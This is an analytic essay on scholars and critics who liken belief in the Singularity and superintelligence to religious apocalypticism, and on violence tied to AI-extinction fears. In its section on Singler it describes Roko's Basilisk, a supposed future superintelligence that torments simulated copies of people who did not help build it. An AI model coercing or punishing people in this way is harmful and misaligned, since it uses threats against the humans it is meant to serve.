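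Garrett's argument about priorities looks good after Covid-19, but Hughes offers little evidence for his explanation. After anthrax letters sent to journalists and senators killed five people in the autumn of 2001, even a government without apocalyptic beliefs would probably have spent more on defense against bioterrorism. Hughes also suggests that governments may have had too little apocalyptic fear about natural plagues. If so, people feared the wrong disease, and we need estimates of the risks to judge which disease they should have feared more.

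His last case is a joint statement by Kurzweil and Joy, who expected the same technologies at about the same time and disagreed only about how likely they were to end well. In 2005 scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people. Kurzweil and Joy condemned the publication because they thought terrorists could use the genome as a recipe for a weapon. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses.

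Hughes treats the statement as a sign of how similar the optimist's and the pessimist's worldviews were. He says that it disturbed their friends in science, who were wary of government secrecy, and that within about a year a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine against the strain. The vaccine is a real benefit of knowing the sequence, but governments could have given the sequence to vaccine researchers without making it public, and the vaccine's success is not evidence of how likely an attack was.

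The statement also fits poorly with Hughes's theory. He presents Kurzweil as the leading utopian and Joy as the leading pessimist, and says that both attitudes lead people to undervalue collective action, but in the statement the two men asked for international agreements and an enormous public research programme. Perhaps they found it easier to think of political responses to influenza because they already knew what a vaccine or a restriction on publishing would look like.

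### The charge that the Singularity Institute was messianic

In the 2012 article, Hughes describes the Singularitarians as a millennialist sect that had outflanked the more academic transhumanists. He thinks libertarians liked the idea of the Singularity because it required no help from the state. If technology is bound to produce a superintelligence, and governments are too slow and stupid to make it safe, only a small group of computer scientists can decide whether it brings catastrophe or paradise. He calls the Singularity Institute the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism. In his view, its almost monastic effort to build a machine that would protect everyone from hostile machines was magical thinking.

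Hughes says he had already made this argument in his 2008 chapter, but the published chapter never mentions Yudkowsky or the institute and contains only the general definition of messianism. The abstract that Cannon quoted in April 2008 doesn't name the institute, and neither does the summary of Hughes's Oxford talk that July in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008). He may have named it in the half-hour talk itself, which Oxford recorded (Hughes 2008, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*), or in a draft, or he may have misremembered. The explicit charge against the institute first appeared in print in 2012.

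Hughes had already called the Singularity "literally a deus ex machina" in the 2002 essay. The phrase means "a god from the machine" and comes from ancient plays in which a god was lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot. He was then describing the Singularity in general, which he said appealed to libertarians because they could wait for it as Christians wait for the Second Coming. By 2012 he was applying the phrase to people who were trying to build the god themselves. This is a different complaint, since people who think everything depends on their own work are not waiting passively.

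The later charge is partly fair. The institute did think that a handful of people might determine the future for everyone, and for most of this period it did not try to win support for legislation. The accusation of "magical thinking" is less fair, because Yudkowsky proposed to understand a machine's goals well enough to design them and said that this would be extremely difficult. He may have been wrong that a small team could do it, but showing this would require examining the technical problem, which Hughes does not do.

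### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky had answered much of this ten years earlier. On 6 January 2002, Hughes asked the Extropians' email list for comments on a first version of his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes 2002). In it he wrote that most Extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic" and that the idea of the Singularity was rooted in an age-old millenarian impulse. Less than two hours later, Yudkowsky replied that these were fighting words in a community of scientifically literate rationalists.

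His main objection was that proponents of the Singularity gave technical reasons for their belief, so a critic had to show that these reasons were inadequate before explaining the belief as religious fervour. People had told satisfying stories about flight for thousands of years, some of them about winged angels, and this did not stop the Wright brothers from flying. The wish to live forever might also come true. He also checked the scholarly source that Hughes cited for the connection with millenarianism, and found that it mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence.

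Yudkowsky also disputed some of Hughes's factual claims. Hughes had written that believers in the Singularity shrugged off catastrophic risks, but Yudkowsky thought he himself had been the most worried person in the list's debate about runaway nanotechnology. He denied that Singularitarians expected only a technical elite to survive, and said he knew of just two people who had found any agreement for such views. He answered the claim that the Singularity needed no collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?"

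The joke obscures a difference over what "collective action" means. The institute was a group of people working together, but Hughes meant persuading the public and changing what governments do. Yudkowsky's next message supports Hughes on that point.

Hughes replied that he wished he had paid more attention to the institute's work, which seemed very constructive. He had not studied it because he could find no political programme there. He said he had millennial longings too and saw no shame in them. He also called Yudkowsky a post-millennialist, someone who thinks that people must work hard to build the kingdom before it can come. Yudkowsky agreed that the institute's vision was about as apolitical as possible, since he saw human politics as only a temporary means to a transhuman end. But he did not accept that "millennial apocalyptic" was a neutral description. Hughes had used the phrase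 in his essay to explain beliefs that he considered false and harmful. Yudkowsky said that if Hughes meant only the universal hope for a better world, he should call it something else.

Yudkowsky was right about this, and Hughes's revision suggests that he saw the point. In the March 2002 version, Hughes wrote that, among millenarian movements, belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded" in rational argument about measurable trends. He now attributed the idea's popularity, rather than its origins, partly to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. This claim is much easier to defend, because an idea can attract people for emotional reasons even if its inventors had good evidence for it.

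Critics have also confused Singularitarians with one another. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan admitted that a 2008 interview had gone badly because he mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. That July, Yudkowsky spoke at the same Oxford conference as Hughes. According to the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, he argued that people who want to land on the Moon must treat it as a goal, not as "a wondrous tale to be told". He wanted people to think about the end of the world in the same way, as engineers facing a problem. He and Hughes thus agreed that people get carried away by stories about the end of the world, but disagreed about whether the institute had done so.

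### Whether the tests can tell bias from a correct belief

A group's belief that it has a unique role in saving the world counts against it only to the extent that mistaken groups hold such beliefs more often than correct ones do. If 80 per cent of mistaken groups and 40 per cent of correct ones hold them, someone who began with even odds should raise the probability that the group is mistaken from 50 to 67 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.2). Hughes gives no figures of this sort, and they would be very hard to collect.

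There are examples on both sides. Leo Szilard, one of the few physicists who foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s, believed that he and a few colleagues had to act before it was too late. He was right, though a quick test for messianism would have classed him as messianic. He drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, so his sense of having a special role led him to engage with the government rather than avoid it.

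The tests do help in deciding how much to trust people's testimony. If I cannot follow the technical argument and am relying on your confidence, it matters that you would find the conclusion thrilling or would be the hero if it were true. Your motives hardly matter once I can check the argument myself.

They may be even more useful for examining yourself, which is how Hughes recommended using them. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, a contributor to Yudkowsky's website Less Wrong recalls giving too much weight to other people's poorly considered opinions, but also believing as a high-school student that God had planned for him to save the human race. Someone who has made both mistakes has to look at the evidence in each case rather than just resolve to be more modest or more confident.

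The millennialist label can also be applied to those who use it, including Hughes. He saw technoprogressives as the practical wing of transhumanism, who wanted collective action to ensure that automation freed people from work. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a hostile blog post, treated this wing as a more progressive version of the same cult. Who is right depends on whether the predicted machines are coming and whether the policies would work.

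Hughes's advice to ask how political action could change what happens holds up best. Even someone with excellent reasons to expect a catastrophe should be able to answer that question. Yudkowsky answered it in 2008, when he argued that majority strategies take decades and that there might not be time. That is a judgement about politics, and he could have been wrong about it without being influenced by a millennial impulse.

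### The prediction of violence

In the 2008 chapter, Hughes expected violence whenever millenarians decide that particular researchers, politicians or companies have a special role in the end of the world. His example was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against modern technology. Someone who thinks that one engineer is bringing about the apocalypse may try to attack that engineer, whereas a regulator who thinks that any laboratory might do harm will write rules for the whole field.

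In 2012 Hughes went further and wrote of "a growing likelihood of violent confrontation". He wondered why most Singularitarians had done no more about the danger of hostile machines than give a few dollars to research. He supposed it was because they had not grown up with guns, saw the computer as their tool for change, and rarely lived near people who shared their views. He was more worried about apocalyptic Christians and other armed, close-knit groups. The retired minister Tom Horn, for example, taught that Satan would use transhumanist technologies to create hybrids of humans and demonic angels.

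Some attacks had already happened when Hughes made his prediction, so they gave him good reason for it but cannot confirm it. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a technological university near Mexico City, and a group opposed to nanotechnology claimed responsibility. Hughes describes a loose alliance of anarchists in Europe and Latin America who claimed responsibility for this and other attacks, including the shooting of a nuclear-engineering executive in Italy and attempts to bomb laboratories. They cited Kaczynski and warned of mind control and self-replicating machines that would destroy the earth. Their list of dozens of targets included Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute.

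The best-known violence since then has been linked to the Zizians, a small group that had broken away from the community around Less Wrong, rather than to the Christian groups Hughes feared. In January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont with two people linked to the group. The Associated Press linked the Zizians to six deaths in three states: the agent, two associates of the group, a landlord in California and the parents of another associate. Prosecutors charged several people, but the AP reported that the group's goals were unclear and that its members wrote online about subjects ranging from radical veganism and gender identity to artificial intelligence.

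Hughes had thought that people from this milieu were unlikely to turn violent because they lacked guns and did not live together. The Zizians had guns and lived together for long periods, so he may have been right about what keeps people from violence. But their case does not confirm his main prediction, because none of the victims was building a superintelligence and the reported facts do not show that fear of one was the motive.

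A case from April 2026 fits the prediction better. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a man from Texas, alleging that he had also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. They said he was carrying a document that warned AI would cause human extinction and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. If the allegations are true, he blamed particular people for a catastrophe he expected, as Hughes had described in 2008.

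In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a critic of the movement also warned that some people who feared an AI apocalypse had entertained the idea of assassinating researchers, and that true believers might seriously harm others. The article also discusses an essay in *Time* in which Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful systems, which governments would enforce by bombing an illegal data centre if necessary. Yudkowsky was proposing that states use force under an agreement. That may be reckless, but it is not an invitation to private violence, and opponents who treat the two as the same make both harder to discuss.

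We cannot tell from one attack on an AI executive how likely such beliefs are to make people violent. A very large number of people now fear that AI could cause human extinction, and very few of them have turned to violence. People also attack executives for reasons unrelated to the end of the world. Still, if Hughes is right that people become violent partly because ordinary politics seems hopeless, governments could reduce the danger by giving them a credible way to be heard.

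Violence by believers is also very weak evidence of whether they are right. John Brown and his followers murdered five men in Kansas in 1856 because he thought God had called him to destroy slavery. He had every symptom that Hughes associates with dangerous millennialism, yet he was right about how evil slavery was.

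## Scholars of religion on superintelligence, and the replies

James Hughes borrowed his types of millennialism from Christian theology to explain why other transhumanists neglected politics. Scholars of religion have compared transhumanism with religion more closely, and most ask where the hopes for superintelligence come from and what they do for the people who hold them. The best known is Robert Geraci, an American professor of religious studies who read Moravec and Kurzweil alongside Jewish and Christian texts from about two thousand years earlier.

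### Geraci's comparison with ancient apocalypses

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three main features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. Geraci's evidence includes the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, whose writers were trying to make sense of the Roman destruction of the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. "Apocalyptic AI" is his name for popular science that promises much the same things through computers. He uses "apocalyptic" in the scholarly sense, which allows for a good ending.

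Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, matches the features to two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, roughly as follows:

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil powers rule, and good people suffer | Bodies hold minds back, so people learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new world | God will soon defeat evil and found a perfect kingdom | Intelligent machines will soon spread through space and turn the universe into a vast thinking computer |
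| New bodies | The saved live forever in glorified, angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines, and may bring back the dead as simulations |
| Certainty | It is God's plan | Evolution and the laws of progress make it inevitable |

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) also compare Moravec's predictions to the Book of Revelation, since both have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec expects people to live comfortably on Earth while robots do the work, and then biological life to end.

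The fit is weakest in the first row. The complaint in 4 Ezra is that God let a wicked empire prosper, whereas the slowness of human brains is no one's fault. Moravec's future has no villains and no last judgement. Geraci can call both complaints "alienation" only because the word covers almost anyone who badly wants the world to be different, including people who campaign against malaria.

The more specific parallels between transhumanist and religious ideas are better evidence of a connection because they are less likely to arise independently. For example, Moravec and Kurzweil both discuss raising the dead, an idea that fast computers do not by themselves suggest.

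### Likeness, descent and social function

Geraci claims that belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading results from pervasive Judaeo-Christian beliefs, as well as resembling them. In the 2019 introduction, he and Robinson say that Moravec and Kurzweil "borrow their structure" from ancient apocalypticism. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, ThePrint's extract from one of his later books, traces the salvation promised by science and technology back to Christian theology.

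Reading the books can show that the ideas are alike, but showing that the newer ones descend from the older ones requires evidence of how the ideas travelled, or evidence that people who never met the older ideas do not arrive at the newer ones. In an essay for CenSAMM, Geraci suggests a route through Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction writers, who he says influenced Moravec, who first published his argument in the magazine *Analog* in 1978. That leaves the link from Clarke back to the Book of Revelation unexplained. People can also want to escape death without Christian influence, since the first emperor of China sent expeditions to look for an elixir of immortality two centuries before Christ was born.

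Geraci also compares the West with Japan. In Shinto, made objects can have spiritual power as well as natural ones, so a robot can have a place in religious life without becoming a saviour. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist sculpture. Geraci concludes that religion affects how people receive robots and that Apocalyptic AI is not the only story people can tell about them.

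The Japanese examples support that conclusion, but they don't show that Westerners got their story from the Bible, because Japan differs from the United States in many other ways. The investor Masayoshi Son, one of the most vocal believers in superintelligence, is also Japanese. He may have picked up the idea while studying in California, but he found it convincing without a Christian culture at home.

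Geraci's fieldwork is mainly relevant to the social function of these beliefs. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the virtual world Second Life. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, although many of them had read *Mind Children*. He also surveyed robotics hobbyists, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. He calls this widespread popularity, but respondents chose to take part, most had read none of the books, and those who had read Moravec did not necessarily believe him.

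Geraci argues that the ideas attract money and prestige because they combine religious comfort with the authority of science. He notes that Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and that a congressional committee discussed the Singularity in a 2007 report. He says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. This shows that politicians were listening, but they also had ordinary commercial reasons to fund the research. Geraci also counts a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as a sign of the idea's growing importance. It may be, but most of the contributors thought the Singularity was centuries away or impossible.

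He considers transhumanism a religious movement, using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as "the negotiation of what it means to be human ...". By that definition, much philosophy is religious too. The definition may help us see what transhumanist groups offer their members, but it is irrelevant to whether their forecasts are accurate.

Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, thinks Geraci left out something more important. Geraci and Robinson, who published the critique in their own symposium, say Ali objects that the analysis ignores the history and politics of race and colonialism.

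### Whether Moravec and Kurzweil are transhumanists

Geraci treats Apocalyptic AI as one branch of transhumanism. In *“The Singularity is near!” Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021), Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg, argues that this conflates two groups. In Krüger's account, transhumanists come out of 1960s California, want to improve human beings, and focus on practical matters such as diets, drugs, prosthetics and freezing the dead. Moravec, Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler are "technological posthumanists", who expect artificial intelligence to replace people as the carrier of evolution, with human immortality as a welcome side effect. These four wrote from the mid-1980s onwards and, Krüger says, did not refer to the transhumanist movement before the early 2000s.

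If he is right, we can learn little about most transhumanists from Geraci's comparison. Someone could accept every parallel in the table and learn nothing about Hughes, who wants health insurance to cover enhancements, or about Bostrom's proposals for reducing existential risk. Geraci relies mainly on books by other writers.

The distinction suits Moravec much better than Kurzweil. Kurzweil has co-written two guides to living longer, and a documentary about him shows that he was taking 150 vitamin pills a day. Krüger says posthumanists rarely mention this sort of thing. Geraci notes that transhumanist organisations also made Kurzweil and Minsky directors. The two traditions may have begun separately, but they had largely merged by the time Hughes was complaining about Singularitarians.

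Krüger also traces the idea of the Singularity to other sources. In the eighteenth century, French and British writers turned the growth of knowledge into a general law of progress, and many thought progress was speeding up. Americans later added the idea of a frontier that pioneers must cross. After the West was settled, Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's scientific adviser, called science "the endless frontier" in a 1945 report that led to the National Science Foundation. An earlier article, *Gnosis in Cyberspace?* (2005, published under the spelling Krueger), discusses European media philosophers' comparison with Gnosticism, an ancient movement that sought to free the spirit from the material world. Gnosticism would be a closer match than Paul for people who want to leave their bodies behind.

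There are so many possible sources that it is hard to be confident about any one of them. Some may be related, since Christianity probably influenced the Enlightenment belief in progress as well. But someone could come to expect ever faster progress from reading Condorcet, without having read the Book of Revelation.

### Singler's observations of hope and despair

The 2019 symposium grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, at the former home of a religious community that had believed Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. One of the speakers, the British anthropologist Beth Singler, argued that anxiety lies behind both people's hopes and their fears about AI.

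The hopeful group was a philosophical society founded by undergraduates. It held a two-day conference at a British university in 2016. About 60 people came, most of them young white men. One speaker said there was a strong ethical duty to abolish unpleasant experience in all sentient beings, by redesigning minds so that people would be happier from birth. He told the audience to act on this and not just write journal articles. When Singler suggested that the society's search for the ultimate ground of the good sounded rather like talk about God, members strongly denied it.

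She studied despair by reading the discussions on Less Wrong without joining in. In a 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered the question about religion held no religious views. Her main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in 2010. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. Anyone who read the argument would therefore be in danger. Yudkowsky said the post had done some readers psychological harm, and he banned the subject. Several members noticed the resemblance to hell, and to Blaise Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists.

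During the hopeful group's conference, the program AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A speaker was delighted because he had won a bet about when this would happen. Online, someone who had watched a whole game said they were now scared.

Singler's observations show that these ideas affect how people feel and what they do, which a comparison of books can miss. Her explanation is harder to assess because it counts hopeful people as anxious for disliking the world as it is, and despairing people as anxious for fearing the world to come. It is hard to imagine anyone with strong views about the future who would not count as anxious by this standard. The Basilisk is also an extreme case, and it became famous partly because Yudkowsky tried to suppress it.

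### The differences that Singularitarians point to

The lawyer and bioethics commentator Smith (2011) asked whether the Singularity was simply a materialist version of the Rapture, in which Christ lifts believers to heaven. He said that both happen at a specific moment and that belief in both rests on faith. Singularitarians have often heard this comparison, and they usually reply by listing the differences.

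The most obvious difference from religion is that the causes are natural. Singularity Utopia (2011), a pseudonymous enthusiast, called the Singularity the opposite of religion in *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, because it requires confidence in human science and skill rather than in supernatural powers. This difference matters a great deal for deciding whether the forecast is true, because we can measure computing power and test what machines can do, and we would notice if progress stopped for good. It matters less to Geraci, who knows that the writers he studies reject God but argues that evolution takes God's role in their story.

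Singularitarians also reply that the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do. A Christian who expects the Rapture is sure that God will win, whereas Yudkowsky thinks humanity may well lose, depending partly on how carefully people design the machines. This is a good answer for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It works only partly for Kurzweil, who thinks the Singularity will come whatever happens but that people can make it safer, and it does not work for Moravec. It also would not persuade a postmillennialist, who likewise believes that people have to build God's kingdom themselves.

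Finally, transhumanists don't promise a reward for believing. The Rapture takes only the faithful, but a superintelligence that cured ageing could cure sceptics too. Krüger, who is otherwise keen on the parallels, accepts this difference. He says that salvation in Jewish and Christian tradition depends on God's judgement of how you have lived, while all the posthumanists offer immortality to everyone. He finds universal salvation stated explicitly only among the Universalists, in a profession of faith of 1803, and mentions in passing that Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian. But the theologian Origen was already exploring the idea in the third century.

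Roko's Basilisk is an exception, since it threatens people who fail to help, but most Singularitarians never accepted it. A believer who takes vitamins to live until 2045 might also do better than a sceptic who doesn't, but any benefit would come from the vitamins rather than the belief.

Krüger adds a difference that makes the religious account clearer. The Book of Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in detail, down to its walls and gates, whereas Vinge says nobody can know what comes after the Singularity.

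Together, the differences show that someone can be a Singularitarian without holding a religious belief in the ordinary sense. Some Singularitarians may still lack good evidence for their views, and some may have the emotional needs that religion often meets.

### Whether the origin of a belief matters

Suppose Geraci is right that the idea of uploading minds descends from Christianity, and Moravec would never have thought of it if he had grown up without that religion. Would that make his forecast any less likely to be true?

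In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave the Big Bang its name, disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the Book of Genesis. The theory did resemble Genesis, and Lemaître's faith may have made him more willing to consider that the universe had a beginning. But physical evidence settled the question. In 1964 two radio astronomers, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, accidentally detected radiation left over from the early universe, which supporters of the Big Bang had predicted.

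Geraci usually respects this distinction. In 2010 he wrote that the religious character of Apocalyptic AI deserved public debate whether or not its predictions were accurate. In the later essay for CenSAMM, he went further and said that the connections with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. He then granted that Kurzweil has an advantage over ancient visionaries, because people can measure technological progress. His remaining objections were about technology and economics, such as the impossibility of perpetual exponential growth, and they don't depend on the comparison with religion. In 2018 he doubted that a program which suggested replies to emails was a step towards godlike machines. That example now looks weaker, because language models have since learned to do far more, though mind uploading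 still seems a long way off.

Krüger has a similar difficulty. He says at the outset that he is not evaluating whether the Singularity is feasible, but concludes that it "proves to be a cultural rather than a technological idea". His history explains why the idea appeals to Americans, but the idea could be both cultural and technological, and he would have to examine the technology to show otherwise.

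Thelot (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from similar evidence in *The AI Apocalypse*. Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Fears about AI follow the same pattern, with mass unemployment as the trials and the researchers who solve the alignment problem as the rescuers. Thelot says these similarities make the warnings less important for policymaking and more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

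This does not follow, because true and false warnings can both fit the pattern, so we can't use it to tell them apart. To illustrate a secular rescue, Thelot imagines scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. If astronomers found a real asteroid heading for Earth, the story would have most of the six stages: a warning, a period of panic, a threat to everyone, and a rescue if the mission succeeded. Ignoring the warning because it sounded like Revelation would be a terrible mistake.

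Thelot also builds the pattern by combining the views of people who disagree with each other. The promise of escape from our bodies comes from Kurzweil, and the threat of extinction from people like Yudkowsky. In the Christian story, the catastrophe must come before paradise. Those who warn about AI think that we could have the benefits without a catastrophe, and that no paradise would follow one. Thelot is more persuasive in asking who would be saved, since expensive technologies may reach only the rich and today's systems already make more mistakes with black and brown faces. But this concern is a reason to take AI policy more seriously, and it does not depend on the comparison with religion.

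The chapter by Singler and Watts (2024) in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence* argues more modestly that AI can be seen as a "millenarian project" because a machine with general human-level intelligence always seems to lie in the future. This captures something about how people talk, but the same reasoning would make nuclear fusion a millenarian project too. Engineers often take far longer than they promised, and such delays don't show that they treat their work as a religion.

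A history like Geraci's can make us more careful about giving weight to the number of believers. If our culture inclines people to expect an imminent transformation whatever the evidence, we learn little from how many of them expect one and have to examine their reasons instead.

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set out Good's reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010) as a series of premises that people could attack one at a time. He regretted that academics had mostly ignored the subject, perhaps because it sounded speculative. He allowed for obstacles such as wars, natural disasters and deliberate efforts to stop the research, and he allowed centuries for researchers to reach human-level AI, while enthusiasts usually spoke of decades. A critic can answer him by arguing, for instance, that each improvement in intelligence will be harder to find than the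 last, but the conclusion's resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't help anyone assess the premises.

### The charge that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

In "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic" (2012), the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compared belief in the Singularity with belief in miracles. Both concern momentous events that nobody has observed and that lie far away in time. Such a belief could rest on a proof from premises that everybody accepts, or on strong empirical evidence. They argued that belief in the Singularity has neither, and that those who hold it are therefore fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They did not conclude that the Singularity won't happen.

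Krüger calls this kind of treatment undifferentiated and polemical, but it avoids the mistake of judging the belief by its origins. Bringsjord and his co-authors ask what supports the belief, and they are right that Good's few lines are not a proof and that a graph of computing power is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

Their argument is strongest against people who are certain, such as those who are sure that the Singularity will arrive in 2045, a belief that goes well beyond the evidence. Believing that there is a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion this century requires much weaker evidence, which may exist. Being sure that it will never happen also requires good grounds. Unlike the evidence for an ancient miracle, which usually can't change, the evidence here can, because researchers keep building new AI systems and testing how much of AI research these can do.

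In "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" (2012), Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher in New Zealand, criticized a narrower claim, the promise that people will live on as software. Krüger reports that she also compared Kurzweil with the medieval theologian Anselm of Canterbury. Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and Anselm said much the same about the light in which God dwells. Kurzweil could have chosen the image without having read Anselm, since everyone knows what it is like to look at the sun.

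The charge that transhumanists rely on faith applies much more strongly to immortality than to superintelligence. We could test whether a machine outperforms people at every intellectual task. But if someone copied your brain into a computer, the copy would say that it was you whether or not you had survived, so no test of its behaviour could show which was true. People who let a surgeon destroy their brain because they accepted Moravec's theory of personal identity would be trusting a philosophical argument with their lives. They might have good arguments, but they couldn't check the result beforehand.

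### Those who welcome the comparison

Some transhumanists don't mind being called religious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which Lincoln Cannon and others founded in 2006, holds that science and technology are among the means God has provided for people to become like him. Mormons already believed that human beings could be exalted to a divine state and that they must help bring this about. Cannon and his colleagues find the parallels between transhumanism and prophecy encouraging because they think the prophecies are true. An atheist who counts the same parallels against transhumanism is relying on a prior judgement about religion.

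William Sims Bainbridge, an American sociologist of religion, also sees that technology and religion promise similar things. While running a programme at the National Science Foundation, he belonged to the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to preserve people's minds by uploading them. But according to Geraci, he expects technology to end religion by delivering rewards for which religion can offer only psychological substitutes.

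Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, started a church. Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski registered the church, Way of the Future, with the American tax authorities and told them it would be devoted to the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He argued that something a billion times smarter than a person would in effect be a god, though not one that causes lightning or hurricanes. Such a god's only power over nature would come from intelligence and machinery, so a believer in the God of the Bible could reasonably say that Levandowski had only changed the meaning of the word "god".

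Others have drawn on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought evolution was bringing all minds together towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Frank Tipler tried to turn the Omega Point into a physical theory. In it, the universe will eventually stop expanding and collapse. Before the end, life, by then running on computers, will process an infinite amount of information, enough to bring back everyone who has ever lived. Tipler identifies this final state with God and regards Kurzweil's Singularity as a small event on the way.

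Tipler is the clearest case of the intellectual descent that Geraci looks for in Moravec and Kurzweil, because he openly says where he got the idea. He also claimed that the universe would eventually collapse, which astronomers could check. In 1998 two teams found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes a collapse look very unlikely. In a 2013 interview that Krüger quotes, Tipler still described the approach to the final singularity as if it were certain.

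## Critics of the policy-oriented strand

The transhumanists who asked governments to deal with superintelligence hoped to sound more sensible than people waiting for the Singularity. Critics on the left replied that these policy-oriented transhumanists were still promoting the same machines in more polite terms. Other critics, including some transhumanists and technology investors, complain that the policy-oriented group has become too timid and would let fear stop progress.

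### Carrico's attack on Hughes

Dale Carrico, an American rhetorician, shared many of James Hughes's political views, including support for a basic income, and they had sat on the same panel about it in 2005. But in 2009 Carrico wrote a long blog post accusing Hughes of lending respectable politics to a "Robot Cult".

Hughes had presented the basic income as part of transhumanism and the Singularitarians as a subculture on its edge. Carrico argued the reverse. He said that hardly any transhumanists campaigned for a basic income and many would attack it as socialism, whereas nearly all of them took some version of the Singularity seriously. Hughes's surveys don't fit Carrico's claim very well, since they found a left-leaning association in which only a minority expected a Singularity by 2050. But someone can be on the left without campaigning for a basic income, and can take the Singularity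 seriously while expecting it after 2050.

Carrico also objected to a movement that welcomed both socialists and libertarians. He argued that whether automation frees people or impoverishes them depends on who owns the machines, so people who agree only that technology should advance agree on very little. He expected such an alliance to help those who were already powerful. Hughes had claimed that the anti-government right was losing influence, but by Hughes's own later account, the left lost control of the association's board that same year.

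Carrico thought governments should regulate software that distributed its burdens and benefits unfairly, and that talk of superintelligent machines, which he considered nonsense, made this harder to discuss. His objection therefore depends on his own forecast that such machines are not coming, because preparing for them would not be a distraction if they were.

### Gleiberman on "transhumanitarianism"

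Gleiberman developed a similar charge in her 2023 working paper, which draws on two decades of writing by transhumanists and their allies. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Effective altruists try to do the most good with a given amount of money and became known for recommending malaria nets.

In her account, the rebranding began in 2002 with Hughes's case for a democratic transhumanism. She coined the word "transhumanitarianism" for presenting transhumanist aims as a mission to save lives. For example, Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing, pointed out that more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that hardly ever kill the young. He concluded that curing ageing would save more lives than anything else, including feeding the starving.

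This still sounded like the old enthusiasm for technology. Gleiberman thinks warning about existential risk worked much better because of what Roland Barthes called inoculation, in which admitting a project's faults early makes it harder for critics to use them later. She points out that Bostrom, for all his warnings, said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2018 that never building it would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it.

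These quotations show that both men wanted superintelligence eventually. They are weaker evidence that the warnings were a tactic, because someone who sincerely expected great benefits and great dangers would say the same things. To tell sincere warnings from tactical ones, we need to know what people do when safety requires them to give up speed or money.

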